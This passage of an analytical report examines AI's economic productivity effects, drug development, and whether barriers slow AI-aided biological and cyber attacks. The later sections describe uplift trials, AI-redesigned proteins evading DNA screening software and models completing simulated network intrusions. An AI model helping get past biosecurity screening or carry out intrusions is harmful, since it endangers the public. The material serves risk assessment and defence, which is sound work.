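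AI's effect is more likely to be visible in a single sector than in the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. If the sector produces about 5% of GDP, the extra six percentage points added roughly 0.3 percentage points to growth in the whole economy.

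AI may well be the reason, but perhaps not because it made workers more productive. The sector includes data centres, which produce a lot of computing with very few people. When a company fills a new data centre with chips and rents them out, output per worker rises even if no engineer works any faster. Building data centres also adds to GDP straight away, apart from whatever the builders import, even if nobody finds a good use for them. Carollo and colleagues report that this investment has climbed sharply, so building data centres for AI has probably added more to GDP than using AI has.

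### Why the gains shrink on the way

Narayanan and Kapoor describe stages of diffusion, from invention to the reorganisation of whole firms, that help to explain this pattern. Programming is the furthest through these stages. Elsewhere, many firms have bought a product and changed little else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory in the order of the work.

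Code review at the company that He and colleagues studied is a small example of why rearranging work matters. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The extra code would have piled up if every change had still needed a careful human check. Instead, the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also became more likely to approve changes without commenting.

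Here a human bottleneck eased within months because the company allowed it. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure does not capture security holes or code that nobody will understand in five years. The company could take that risk with customer support software, but a hospital or an aircraft maker would probably have kept the queue.

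Reorganising also costs money before it earns any. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting fall and rise in measured productivity the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. One year it takes ten of them off their usual work to clean up its records, redesign jobs and train everyone to use AI. Sales fall from $10 million to $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The firm has built something valuable, but statisticians don't count new habits and procedures as investment the way they count a new machine. The next year all 100 return to normal work and produce $11.5 million. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, although the real improvement since the start is 15%.

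The official figures are therefore too low at first and too high later. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting this hidden investment for computer hardware and software would have made American total factor productivity about 16% higher by the end of 2017. But the J-curve can also be used to excuse any disappointing technology, since poor results look the same whether or not a later gain is coming. The explanation requires firms to be putting serious effort into reorganising, which seems unlikely when their executives use AI for an hour and a half a week. Low use is a simpler explanation for most firms' lack of results.

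### Developing a drug

Many people hope AI will do the most good in medicine, where developing a drug takes a particularly long series of steps. Scientists choose a target in the body, find a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule in cells and animals. They then test it in people in three phases: a small trial mainly for safety, a larger one to see whether the drug works, and a very large one to confirm that it does. Finally, a regulator reviews the evidence.

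AI helps most at the start of drug development, where it can predict the shapes of proteins, propose molecules and rule out many of those likely to be toxic. It can also draft the paperwork for clinical trials and search medical records for suitable patients. But it can't shorten the wait to see whether a tumour grows back. If regulators want to know how many patients are alive after five years, the trial takes at least five years.

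Suppose a drug takes four years to discover, one to test in animals, six to test in people and one to review. If AI cut discovery to one year, the total would fall from twelve years to nine, and even instant discovery would leave eight years of testing and review.

Choosing better drugs would help much more. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients. If AI raised that to two in ten, the same trials would produce twice as many medicines. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed the first phase of trials, well above the usual rate, but only four of ten had passed the second, which is about normal. The samples are tiny and the molecules came from older systems. But if the pattern holds, AI has become better at finding safe molecules without becoming better at finding effective ones. Effectiveness is harder to achieve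 because it depends on understanding the disease, and animals are often a poor guide to human disease.

Ruxandra Teslo, a biologist who writes about drug policy, concludes that drug development is held back mainly by a shortage of evidence from people, and that reformers should make this evidence cheaper to collect. She proposes making small early trials easier to start, as in Australia, where an ethics committee approves most of them and the company only has to notify the regulator. She would also buy the regulatory files of failed biotech companies and make them available to others, so that new firms can learn from them what regulators want.

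The first proposal would matter more with good AI, because a laboratory with a thousand promising molecules gains more from cheap trials than one with ten. The trials would also give AI systems human data to learn from. So AI and easier trials are complements, and governments control how easy trials are. Teslo's reforms would not shorten the long final trials much, but better early evidence would mean fewer wasted final trials.

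### Signs that the statistics miss something

The strongest evidence against the gloomy figures is that customers pay a great deal for AI. Carollo and colleagues say AI model developers have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. Press reports put annual revenue at the largest of them in the tens of billions of dollars. These revenue figures are uncertain because many come from unnamed sources and most are "run rates", which multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve and so mislead if that month was unusual.

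Even accurate revenue figures would be an imperfect measure of value. Customers normally pay for something only if they expect it to be worth more than the price, so revenue could greatly understate the benefit. But firms can be wrong, and some are spending investors' money on experiments. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The tool's cost per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. But if an engineer costs $15,000 a month, $856 is less than 6% of that, so the company would still benefit even if the true productivity gain were only 10%. Revenue can therefore grow quickly even if AI has only a modest effect on productivity.

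If American customers paid AI companies $100 billion a year, that would be about 0.3% of GDP. For the benefit to reach 3% of GDP, customers would have to gain ten dollars for every dollar they paid.

GDP also leaves out most of the value of free services, such as a chatbot explaining a medical letter. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans in 2025 how much money they would want for giving up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. With about 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year, nearly all of it missing from GDP. People's answers to such questions are rough, and some of this value replaces what they used to get free from search engines.

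These measures also miss software that companies write for themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI. None of that software appears in an app store, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data leaves it out. Measured software sales can even fall when a firm stops paying for a program and builds a replacement cheaply.

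Many of the systems are also too new to have had much effect. Most of the three years that Yotzov and colleagues asked about came before capable coding agents. At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers took about nine months of using AI to double their output, even with every encouragement. At that pace, a firm that started in early 2026 would see its full gain around the end of the year, and a firm that also had to retrain staff and change contracts would take longer.

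### A small gain or a late one?

We would expect weak national figures in 2026 whether AI adds little to the economy or its gains are delayed, so those figures can't show which is true, though more detailed evidence could.

If the gain is only late, a growing share of each improvement in coding should reach users as companies reorganise. So far that share has fallen. With autocomplete alone, Demirer and colleagues found a 36% rise in commits and a 10% rise in releases, so releases rose 28% as much as commits. With all the tools together, commits rose 180% and releases 30%, a ratio of 17%. The gain in releases tripled, but the bottleneck after the coding stage has become more important as coding has improved. A rising ratio over the next two years would support the optimistic view that the gain is only late, especially if people also spent more time or money on the new software.

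Another test is to compare similar firms. By 2028, firms that redesigned their work around AI in 2025 should have a growing productivity lead over competitors that only bought subscriptions. Researchers would have to account for well-run firms adopting new technology sooner, perhaps by comparing branches of one company that got AI at different times. If the early adopters have no such lead after three years, a J-curve is no longer a good explanation.

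If AI is raising productivity across the economy, growth in productivity should speed up first in the industries that use AI most, including those such as accountancy and insurance that don't own data centres. A rise confined to the information sector would suggest that the economy is gaining more from selling computing power than from using it. It would also help to know whether customers keep buying AI services after their trial budgets run out, particularly if AI companies raise prices to cover their costs. In medicine, the most useful measure is the success rate in phase 2 trials.

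The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% by about early 2029. If the same firms again report no effect then, after three more years of better models, it will be hard to blame the delay on the technology being new.

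## Do the barriers that slow AI's benefits also slow biological attacks?

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links could delay AI's benefits and hasten its harms. Faster growth requires improving nearly every link in the chain of production, but an attacker may need to break only one. He imagines a bad actor using AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

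In the weak-link formula for output, disrupting a task can lower total output by much more than expanding it would raise it. In an economy with ten equally important tasks and σ at 0.5, total output rises by about 10% if AI increases the output of one task tenfold, but falls by about 47% if an attacker cuts that task to a tenth of its usual level. Real economies have spare stocks and second suppliers, so the loss would usually be smaller, but shortages during the COVID pandemic spread far from where they began.

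However, attacks have weak links too. An attacker needs know-how, materials, equipment and time, and the attack fails if any of these is missing. This is compatible with Jones's argument, which is about how much damage a successful attack does rather than how likely an attack is to succeed.

Biological weapons are a good test because the worst of them could kill millions of people and making one involves a lot of physical work. Some barriers slow drug companies and attackers alike, since both need skilled workers, equipment and time for cells to grow. The attacker skips human trials and the regulator's review, which took seven of the twelve years in the earlier drug example. But an attacker risks arrest by advertising for staff, ordering supplies openly or asking outsiders for help when an experiment fails, all of which a company can do.

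### The arithmetic of attempts

Suppose an attack has ten steps and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The chance that all ten succeed is 35% (0.9¹⁰). If AI makes five of the steps certain, the chance rises to 59% (0.9⁵). That is much worse for the public, but it is less than double the original chance, and the other five steps keep it from rising further, however capable the AI is.

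Most attackers would find some steps much harder than this. If each of the five steps that AI can't help with succeeds only 20% of the time, the same AI raises the overall chance of success from about 1 in 5,300 to about 1 in 3,100, which hardly matters for a single attacker.

But more than one person may try. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

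1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| People who try | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 65% |

When *p* is small, the risk depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, so the number of people who try matters as much as their skill. A thousand unskilled attackers are therefore about as dangerous as ten skilled ones. Jones argues similarly in his slides that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare, and would not be if everyone had one.

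Real attempts aren't fully independent. If nobody without a licence can buy some essential material, a thousand unlicensed attackers are hardly more dangerous than one, because they all fail for the same reason. Such a barrier is much better than one that relies on attackers making mistakes. But it can fail against all of them at once if somebody finds a way round it and tells the others.

AI could make each attempted biological attack more likely to succeed, and it could lead people to try who would otherwise have thought it hopeless.

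### What earlier programmes found hard

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had hundreds of millions of dollars, its own buildings and university-trained scientists. It spent several years trying to make biological weapons and failed. In 1993, members released bacteria from the roof of their building in Tokyo, but apparently nobody fell ill, because the cult had a harmless strain. Aum used a chemical weapon when it attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

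Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for a study published in 2011. They attributed much of the biological programme's failure to missing tacit knowledge and to Aum's strict hierarchy, which made the programme easy to start and fund but made it hard for anyone to judge its progress honestly. They still compared the risk from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, because one failure is a poor guide to how the next attempt will go.

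A chatbot could not have solved some of Aum's problems. It can't supply manual skill, and a leader who ignores his own scientists may ignore a chatbot too. But a competent adviser might have noticed that Aum's strain was harmless. The case therefore doesn't rule out that Aum was held back partly by a lack of know-how that can be written down.

Some governments struggled too, despite having far more resources. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares the advanced Soviet and American programmes with those of Iraq and South Africa, which made much less progress. She argues that organisation explains more of the difference than money, materials and written instructions do. People had to work together for years, in the same place, and pass on what they had learned. When Soviet officials moved production of one weapon to a new factory, the staff had full documentation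 but still needed several years and help from people who had done the work before. Secrecy made it harder to pass on this practical knowledge because it restricted which scientists could talk to each other.

This is good evidence that tacit knowledge slows large programmes, but weaker evidence that it would slow a terrorist in 2026. Armies wanted weapons that would keep in storage and work reliably on a battlefield, while a terrorist could accept something much cruder. Most of these programmes also ended before anyone could order DNA over the internet.

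The record on motive is more encouraging, since many governments could have built biological weapons and chose not to, and the United States gave up its programme in 1969. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the treaty that bans such weapons. A government's biological weapons can also kill people without any decision to use them. In 1979, an accidental release from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

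Sometimes one person has both the skill and the motive for a biological attack. In 2001, somebody posted letters containing lethal bacteria to American politicians and journalists. According to the same Hindustan Times article, the letters infected 22 people and killed five, and cleaning the postal buildings cost more than $200 million. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, but he died before any trial, and a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, he already had the training, equipment and material, and AI would have added little.

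### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on what AI adds comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The trial gave 77 of them the internet plus the leading chatbots of the time, with the safety filters switched off, and gave the other 76 the internet without AI. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

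Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

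Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks after the trial. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could hinder people slightly or help them a lot. Small gains might also compound. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

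The trial found no significant gain of this kind, but it could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Experts and superforecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the sequence. They overestimated the beginners and, on this evidence, probably the AI as well. The AI group lost some confidence in the chatbots over the weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn from video than from text.

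In other ways, the participants had a much easier task than a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues gave them a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask them to combine the steps into one project. The participants also didn't have to hide from the police. But a determined attacker might work for longer than eight weeks, get help from other people, and become better at using AI than the participants did after four hours of training.

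### Were clumsy hands the problem?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reports, from the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks, that the chatbots had often given bad advice. This is another explanation for the result, which many people read as proof that tacit knowledge protects us.

In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set the organisers provided, a puzzle that can be solved entirely on a computer. By the original paper's count, 56 people in the AI group requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so laboratory skills looked like the bottleneck. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and, according to their notebooks, often used them. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method, and the 12 who finished make up 41% of that group.

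That figure is probably too high for the average beginner, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Suppose, generously, that good advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and that 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. If the other tasks had stayed equally hard, the share of people completing the whole sequence would have roughly doubled, from 5% to 10%.

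Rodriguez and colleagues, from the research groups SecureBio and RAND, say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect a new trial might find more uplift. This seems likely, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, so we don't know how much more.

Other scientists at SecureBio think the idea of a tacit knowledge barrier is too crude. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Learning to carry out a procedure's steps in the right order takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing failures that no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest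 route to misuse requires only the basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022.

The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues' claim that expert judgement isn't needed. More than half of the beginners learned to grow cells without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had not expected. But far fewer managed the later tasks, and the students Jia and colleagues have in mind mostly had teachers and working equipment, and didn't have to work in secret. The claim is also hard for outsiders to check, because publishing the evidence for it would be dangerous.

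### Tests on a computer, and stronger models

AI helps beginners much more when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments had up to 13 hours for computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on several tests.

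That study used several of the same mid-2025 models as Hong and colleagues, so a better model can't explain why one study found a large effect and the other didn't. The bottleneck in a laboratory may be physical skill. Another possible explanation is that a test provides a clear question, while a beginner at a bench has to work out what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Better AI would help with the second problem but not much with the first.

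*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists developers' own trials alongside independent ones. Anthropic found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial with 30 experts, and no evidence of it in a 2025 laboratory test with only eight people. But in another Anthropic test, which gave people up to two days to write a plan, those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and those using the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. A real attempt would also need practical knowledge, materials and persistence (Último Segundo, *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA*, 2026).

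After those tests, Anthropic added filters and other protections because it could no longer safely rule out that the model would help people with a basic science education. In September 2026, it reported that within a year its models had matched or beaten experts on some dangerous biology topics, but that this doesn't mean they can do expert-level research on their own. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from the same month, also finds the evidence on uplift mixed, with larger effects on digital work than on laboratory work.

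Stronger models know more, but the developers' results mostly cover answers and plans. The companies also have reasons both to play down and to play up the danger, since calling a model dangerous advertises how capable it is. According to the Greek news site enikos.gr, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on today's biological risk. He is more concerned about models trained directly on genetic data.

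Those specialised models mostly help people who are already experts. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed complete genomes for 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria and might lead to new treatments. A new design might help a well-equipped laboratory a lot, but it is no use to a beginner who can't yet carry out an existing procedure.

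To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI raises the chance of getting the know-how right from 20% to 40%. A lone attacker with a 2% chance of obtaining a laboratory, materials and helpers would go from a 0.4% chance of success to 0.8%. A government that already has all three would go from 20% to 40%. AI doubles the chance in both cases, but it adds 20 percentage points for the government and only 0.4 for the lone attacker.

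In September, Anthropic said it had blocked requests from scientists whose research could have contributed to biological weapons. Some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories, according to enikos.gr. Outsiders can't easily tell whether those scientists were working on weapons, vaccines or defence, but they were not beginners like the people most of the trials study.

### Materials and DNA screening

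Companies that make DNA to order are one of the main checkpoints on an attacker's materials. Many of them use software to check each order for sequences linked to dangerous organisms or toxins, and also check who the customer is. This barrier does little to slow the benefits of AI, because an honest laboratory usually loses only a little time.

Better AI could weaken the screening of DNA orders. In October 2025, a study in *Science* showed that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past the screening software. The researchers worked only on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies had sent out fixes before the study appeared. This good outcome depended on honest researchers finding the gap first. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have since done better than the median expert on tests that included evading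 screening. Checks on customers may also get harder as AI makes false documents more convincing.

AI can also help the screeners, who have an advantage over attackers because they can keep their methods private and update everyone's software at once. An attacker may find out that an order won't pass only when it is rejected. But somebody has to pay for the updates and make sure suppliers install them.

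A bigger weakness is that screening isn't compulsory for everyone. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy for anyone who receives federal money for life sciences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group that campaigns on nuclear and biological risks, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients must buy DNA only from certified suppliers, which have to use screening software that a government agency has tested, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that the software hasn't approved. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

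The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't cover private buyers, though an attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and two bipartisan bills would do much of this. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June asking for compulsory screening. DNA manufacturers signed it too. Compulsory screening would help the careful ones, which currently have to compete with firms that skip the expense.

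An American law would not bind a supplier that sells only in other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects many foreign firms would screen anyway to keep access to the American market, and describes similar efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. Sentinel Bio, which helped to fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen their orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

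Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen orders and that 90% of those would catch a dangerous one. A supplier chosen at random would then stop the order 72% of the time. Someone who could try five suppliers without consequences would have an 81% chance of finding one that let it through. If the first refusal led to an arrest before the next order, the chance would stay at 28%. Reporting therefore matters about as much as screening, and the new policy requires screeners to report flagged orders directly to the authorities. But 28% is still far too high for screening to be the only defence. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep it hard for bad actors to tell which suppliers are careless, since someone who knew could go straight to one of them.

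### Hands for hire

Automated laboratories might one day do the physical work for an attacker who lacks the skill. Earlier this year, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to one. The combined system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of materials for making a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and making a known protein more cheaply is easier than carrying out an unfamiliar project from start to finish.

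If machines took over more of this work, the need for tacit knowledge would protect us less. But an automated laboratory is a business with an owner, an address and customers, so governments could require it to check what it makes and for whom, as they are beginning to do with DNA suppliers. An attacker who used one would need less skill but would have to get past these checks. The danger would be greater if such equipment became cheap enough to keep at home.

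### Police and motive

Even mediocre police work can disrupt an attack. The Japanese police were slow to investigate Aum, but in early 1995 the cult feared a raid and destroyed much of its chemical stock. It then hurriedly made a new batch for the subway attack, and that batch's poorer quality probably saved many lives.

American agencies don't seem well prepared either. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes their record of intercepting biological material as "defined more by luck than by design". Border agents lack standard ways to identify what they seize, and the authorities discovered some unlicensed laboratories only by accident. AI could make attacks harder to detect by reducing the number of helpers an attacker needs, since each helper might talk to the police. It could also make detection easier, because a person who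 asks a company's chatbot for help with a weapon leaves a record on the company's servers, though running a downloaded model on their own computer would avoid this.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to deter a state programme. Defence after an attack helps in both cases, and AI might speed it up. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on new vaccines and medicines and on preventing misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the slow steps in drug development would delay this work too, so a vaccine might arrive long after the attack.

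Few people want mass death, and that may be the most important barrier. Better AI can't weaken this barrier the way it weakens a shortage of knowledge, but it may change how many of those people act. Suppose 500 people in the world would like to cause a pandemic, but only five try because the rest think it is hopeless. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that anyone does is 0.5%. If AI raises the number who try to 50 without making them any better at it, the chance rises to about 5%. If it also doubles each person's chance, the total rises to about 10%.

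Most of that increase comes from people's belief that they could succeed, so exaggerated claims about what AI can do for a beginner might be dangerous. Most of these extra attempts would probably end early, and people who want to kill strangers usually choose simpler weapons. But a failed attempt can still hurt people, and somebody who fails may learn from it.

The motive for a biological attack might in principle come from an AI system rather than a person. But Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI system has ever started a biological weapons project on its own.

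Nobody knows how many people attempt biological attacks today, because failed attempts usually stay hidden. AI companies and DNA suppliers can now count some of them. Anthropic's reports of blocked requests are an early example, though they can't show what the requesters intended or how many used another company's model. Regular reports from all the large developers would show whether the number of serious attempts is rising, which laboratory trials can't measure.

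## Is skill what limits cyberattacks?

Most people have poor defences even against unskilled cyberattackers. They reuse passwords and put off updates, yet only a small fraction of them seem to come to harm in any year. This suggests that a shortage of skill isn't most of what protects us, even though a cyberattack needs only a computer and not a laboratory.

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research try to explain this. An attack on large numbers of people has to make a profit on average across all of them. Knowing a dog's name may let an attacker into an occasional bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. Security engineers often assume that an attacker will find a system's weakest point, which is sensible for a bank with a determined enemy but less so for mass attacks.

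### An attack has to pay on average

AI can increase harm just by making attacks cheaper. Suppose a target is worth $200 to an attacker and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, so an attempt brings in $20 on average. If each attempt costs $100 in labour, the attacker loses an average of $80 per attempt, and would still lose $60 if the chance of success doubled. If AI cuts the cost to $5, the attacker makes an average of $15 per attempt, even though the attack is no cleverer than before.

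Herley had already divided attacks into two kinds in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. A mass attack, such as spam, costs about the same however many people receive it. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so it makes sense only if the attacker can recognise victims who are worth much more than average.

Profitable targets are hard to recognise. In a later article, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley compares the problem to medical screening. By his figures, mammograms detect about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy women, so a positive result is 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among healthy women. If one internet user in 10,000 were profitable to attack, an attacker with an equally accurate test would find only about one profitable target in every 690 people it flagged. Attacking all 690 would cost $69,000 at $100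 each and $3,450 at $5 each. AI could reduce the cost per attempt, and it might also find better signs of who is worth attacking.

The attacker then has to turn access into money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they notice them, so thieves need people who will receive the money and pass it on. Herley argues that a shortage of such people limits this kind of theft much more than a shortage of stolen passwords does. He also cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

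Herley mentioned ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, as just one more way to make money from home computers. It has since become a much bigger business. Cryptocurrency probably helped a lot, since no bank can reverse the payments, and gangs also found that companies would pay far more than individuals. Neither change required criminals to become much better at breaking into computers.

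### What cheap intelligence changes

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to language models. They define the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. Criminals have had to choose between attacking many people in the same crude way and studying a few victims closely. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to let criminals study many victims closely.

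Ransomware gangs have faced the same choice. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes some gangs that run cheap, high-volume campaigns against mid-sized firms and demand relatively small ransoms, and others that mount expensive attacks on large companies.

AI could also make it profitable to attack obscure software. Suppose an attacker earns an average of 50 cents per user. Finding a usable flaw costs $500,000 in a well-protected program with ten million users and $20,000 in a poorly protected one with 10,000 users. The first attack makes a profit of $4.5 million, but the second brings in only $5,000, so it loses $15,000. If AI cut the cost of finding the second flaw to $1,000, that attack would make a profit of $4,000. Many thousands of small programs exist, and their makers have had little reason to defend them well.

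Carlini and colleagues also point out that an attacker can tolerate unreliable AI. If a model invents a flaw 10% of the time, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. A hospital whose AI gave false information 10% of the time would probably stop using it. Unreliability is therefore a bigger barrier to many of AI's benefits than to cyberattacks.

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought some of their attacks were still too expensive to run widely, but expected falling prices to change this. GPT-4o mini, a small model released in 2024, was already more precise than the original GPT-4 on one of their tests, and cost a hundredth as much. They doubted that the language models of the time would help government hackers much, who already have money and skilled staff, because the models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws.

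### How quickly the models have improved

That last judgement was soon out of date. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, the length grows to about 2.8 times its starting value at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second.

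Two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because its tests were too easy. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process.

AISI also runs longer tests in simulated company networks. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. That later version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, which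 it did in three of ten attempts.

These simulations are easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI says its results don't show how the models would do against well-defended systems. But if the simulations resemble the networks of small organisations with no security staff, a criminal with many possible victims could profit from a success rate much lower than six in ten.

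### What happened to losses

Ransomware gives the best data on losses, because researchers can trace many of the payments on public blockchains. The company Chainalysis does this every year.

| Chainalysis's estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total payments, first count | $813 million | $820 million |
| Share of victims who paid | 63.8% | 28.8% |
| Median payment | $12,738 | $59,556 |

The totals come from The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, the shares from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and the medians from Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. The 8% decline in that last headline is misleading because it compares a first count for 2025 with a 2024 total that Chainalysis had since raised to $892 million. Chainalysis expects to raise the 2025 figure too, to about $900 million,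 so payments were roughly flat.

Meanwhile, the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50%. If those claims are accurate, the number of victims who paid fell by about a third (1.5 × 28.8/63.8 = 0.68), though this figure is rough because gangs sometimes lie about their victims. Attackers seem to have made more attempts without getting more money, because most victims refused to pay.

Refusing to pay reduces the attacker's revenue, whereas AI reduces the attacker's costs. In the example with the $200 target, if the share of victims who pay fell as it did in Chainalysis's data, the average revenue per attempt would fall from $20 to about $9. The attack would still be profitable at a cost of $5, but not at $10. Criminals can respond by demanding more from those who still pay, and the rise in the median payment suggests that they have done so or have moved to richer victims.

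Access to hacked networks, which criminals sell each other, has also become cheaper. The Record reports that the typical price has fallen from about $1,400 to $439, and SANS, a security training organisation, gives an average asking price of about $671 for 2025. AI may have increased the supply of access, but the price would also fall if buyers expected fewer victims to pay. Someone who lacks the skill to break into a network can now buy access for a few hundred dollars.

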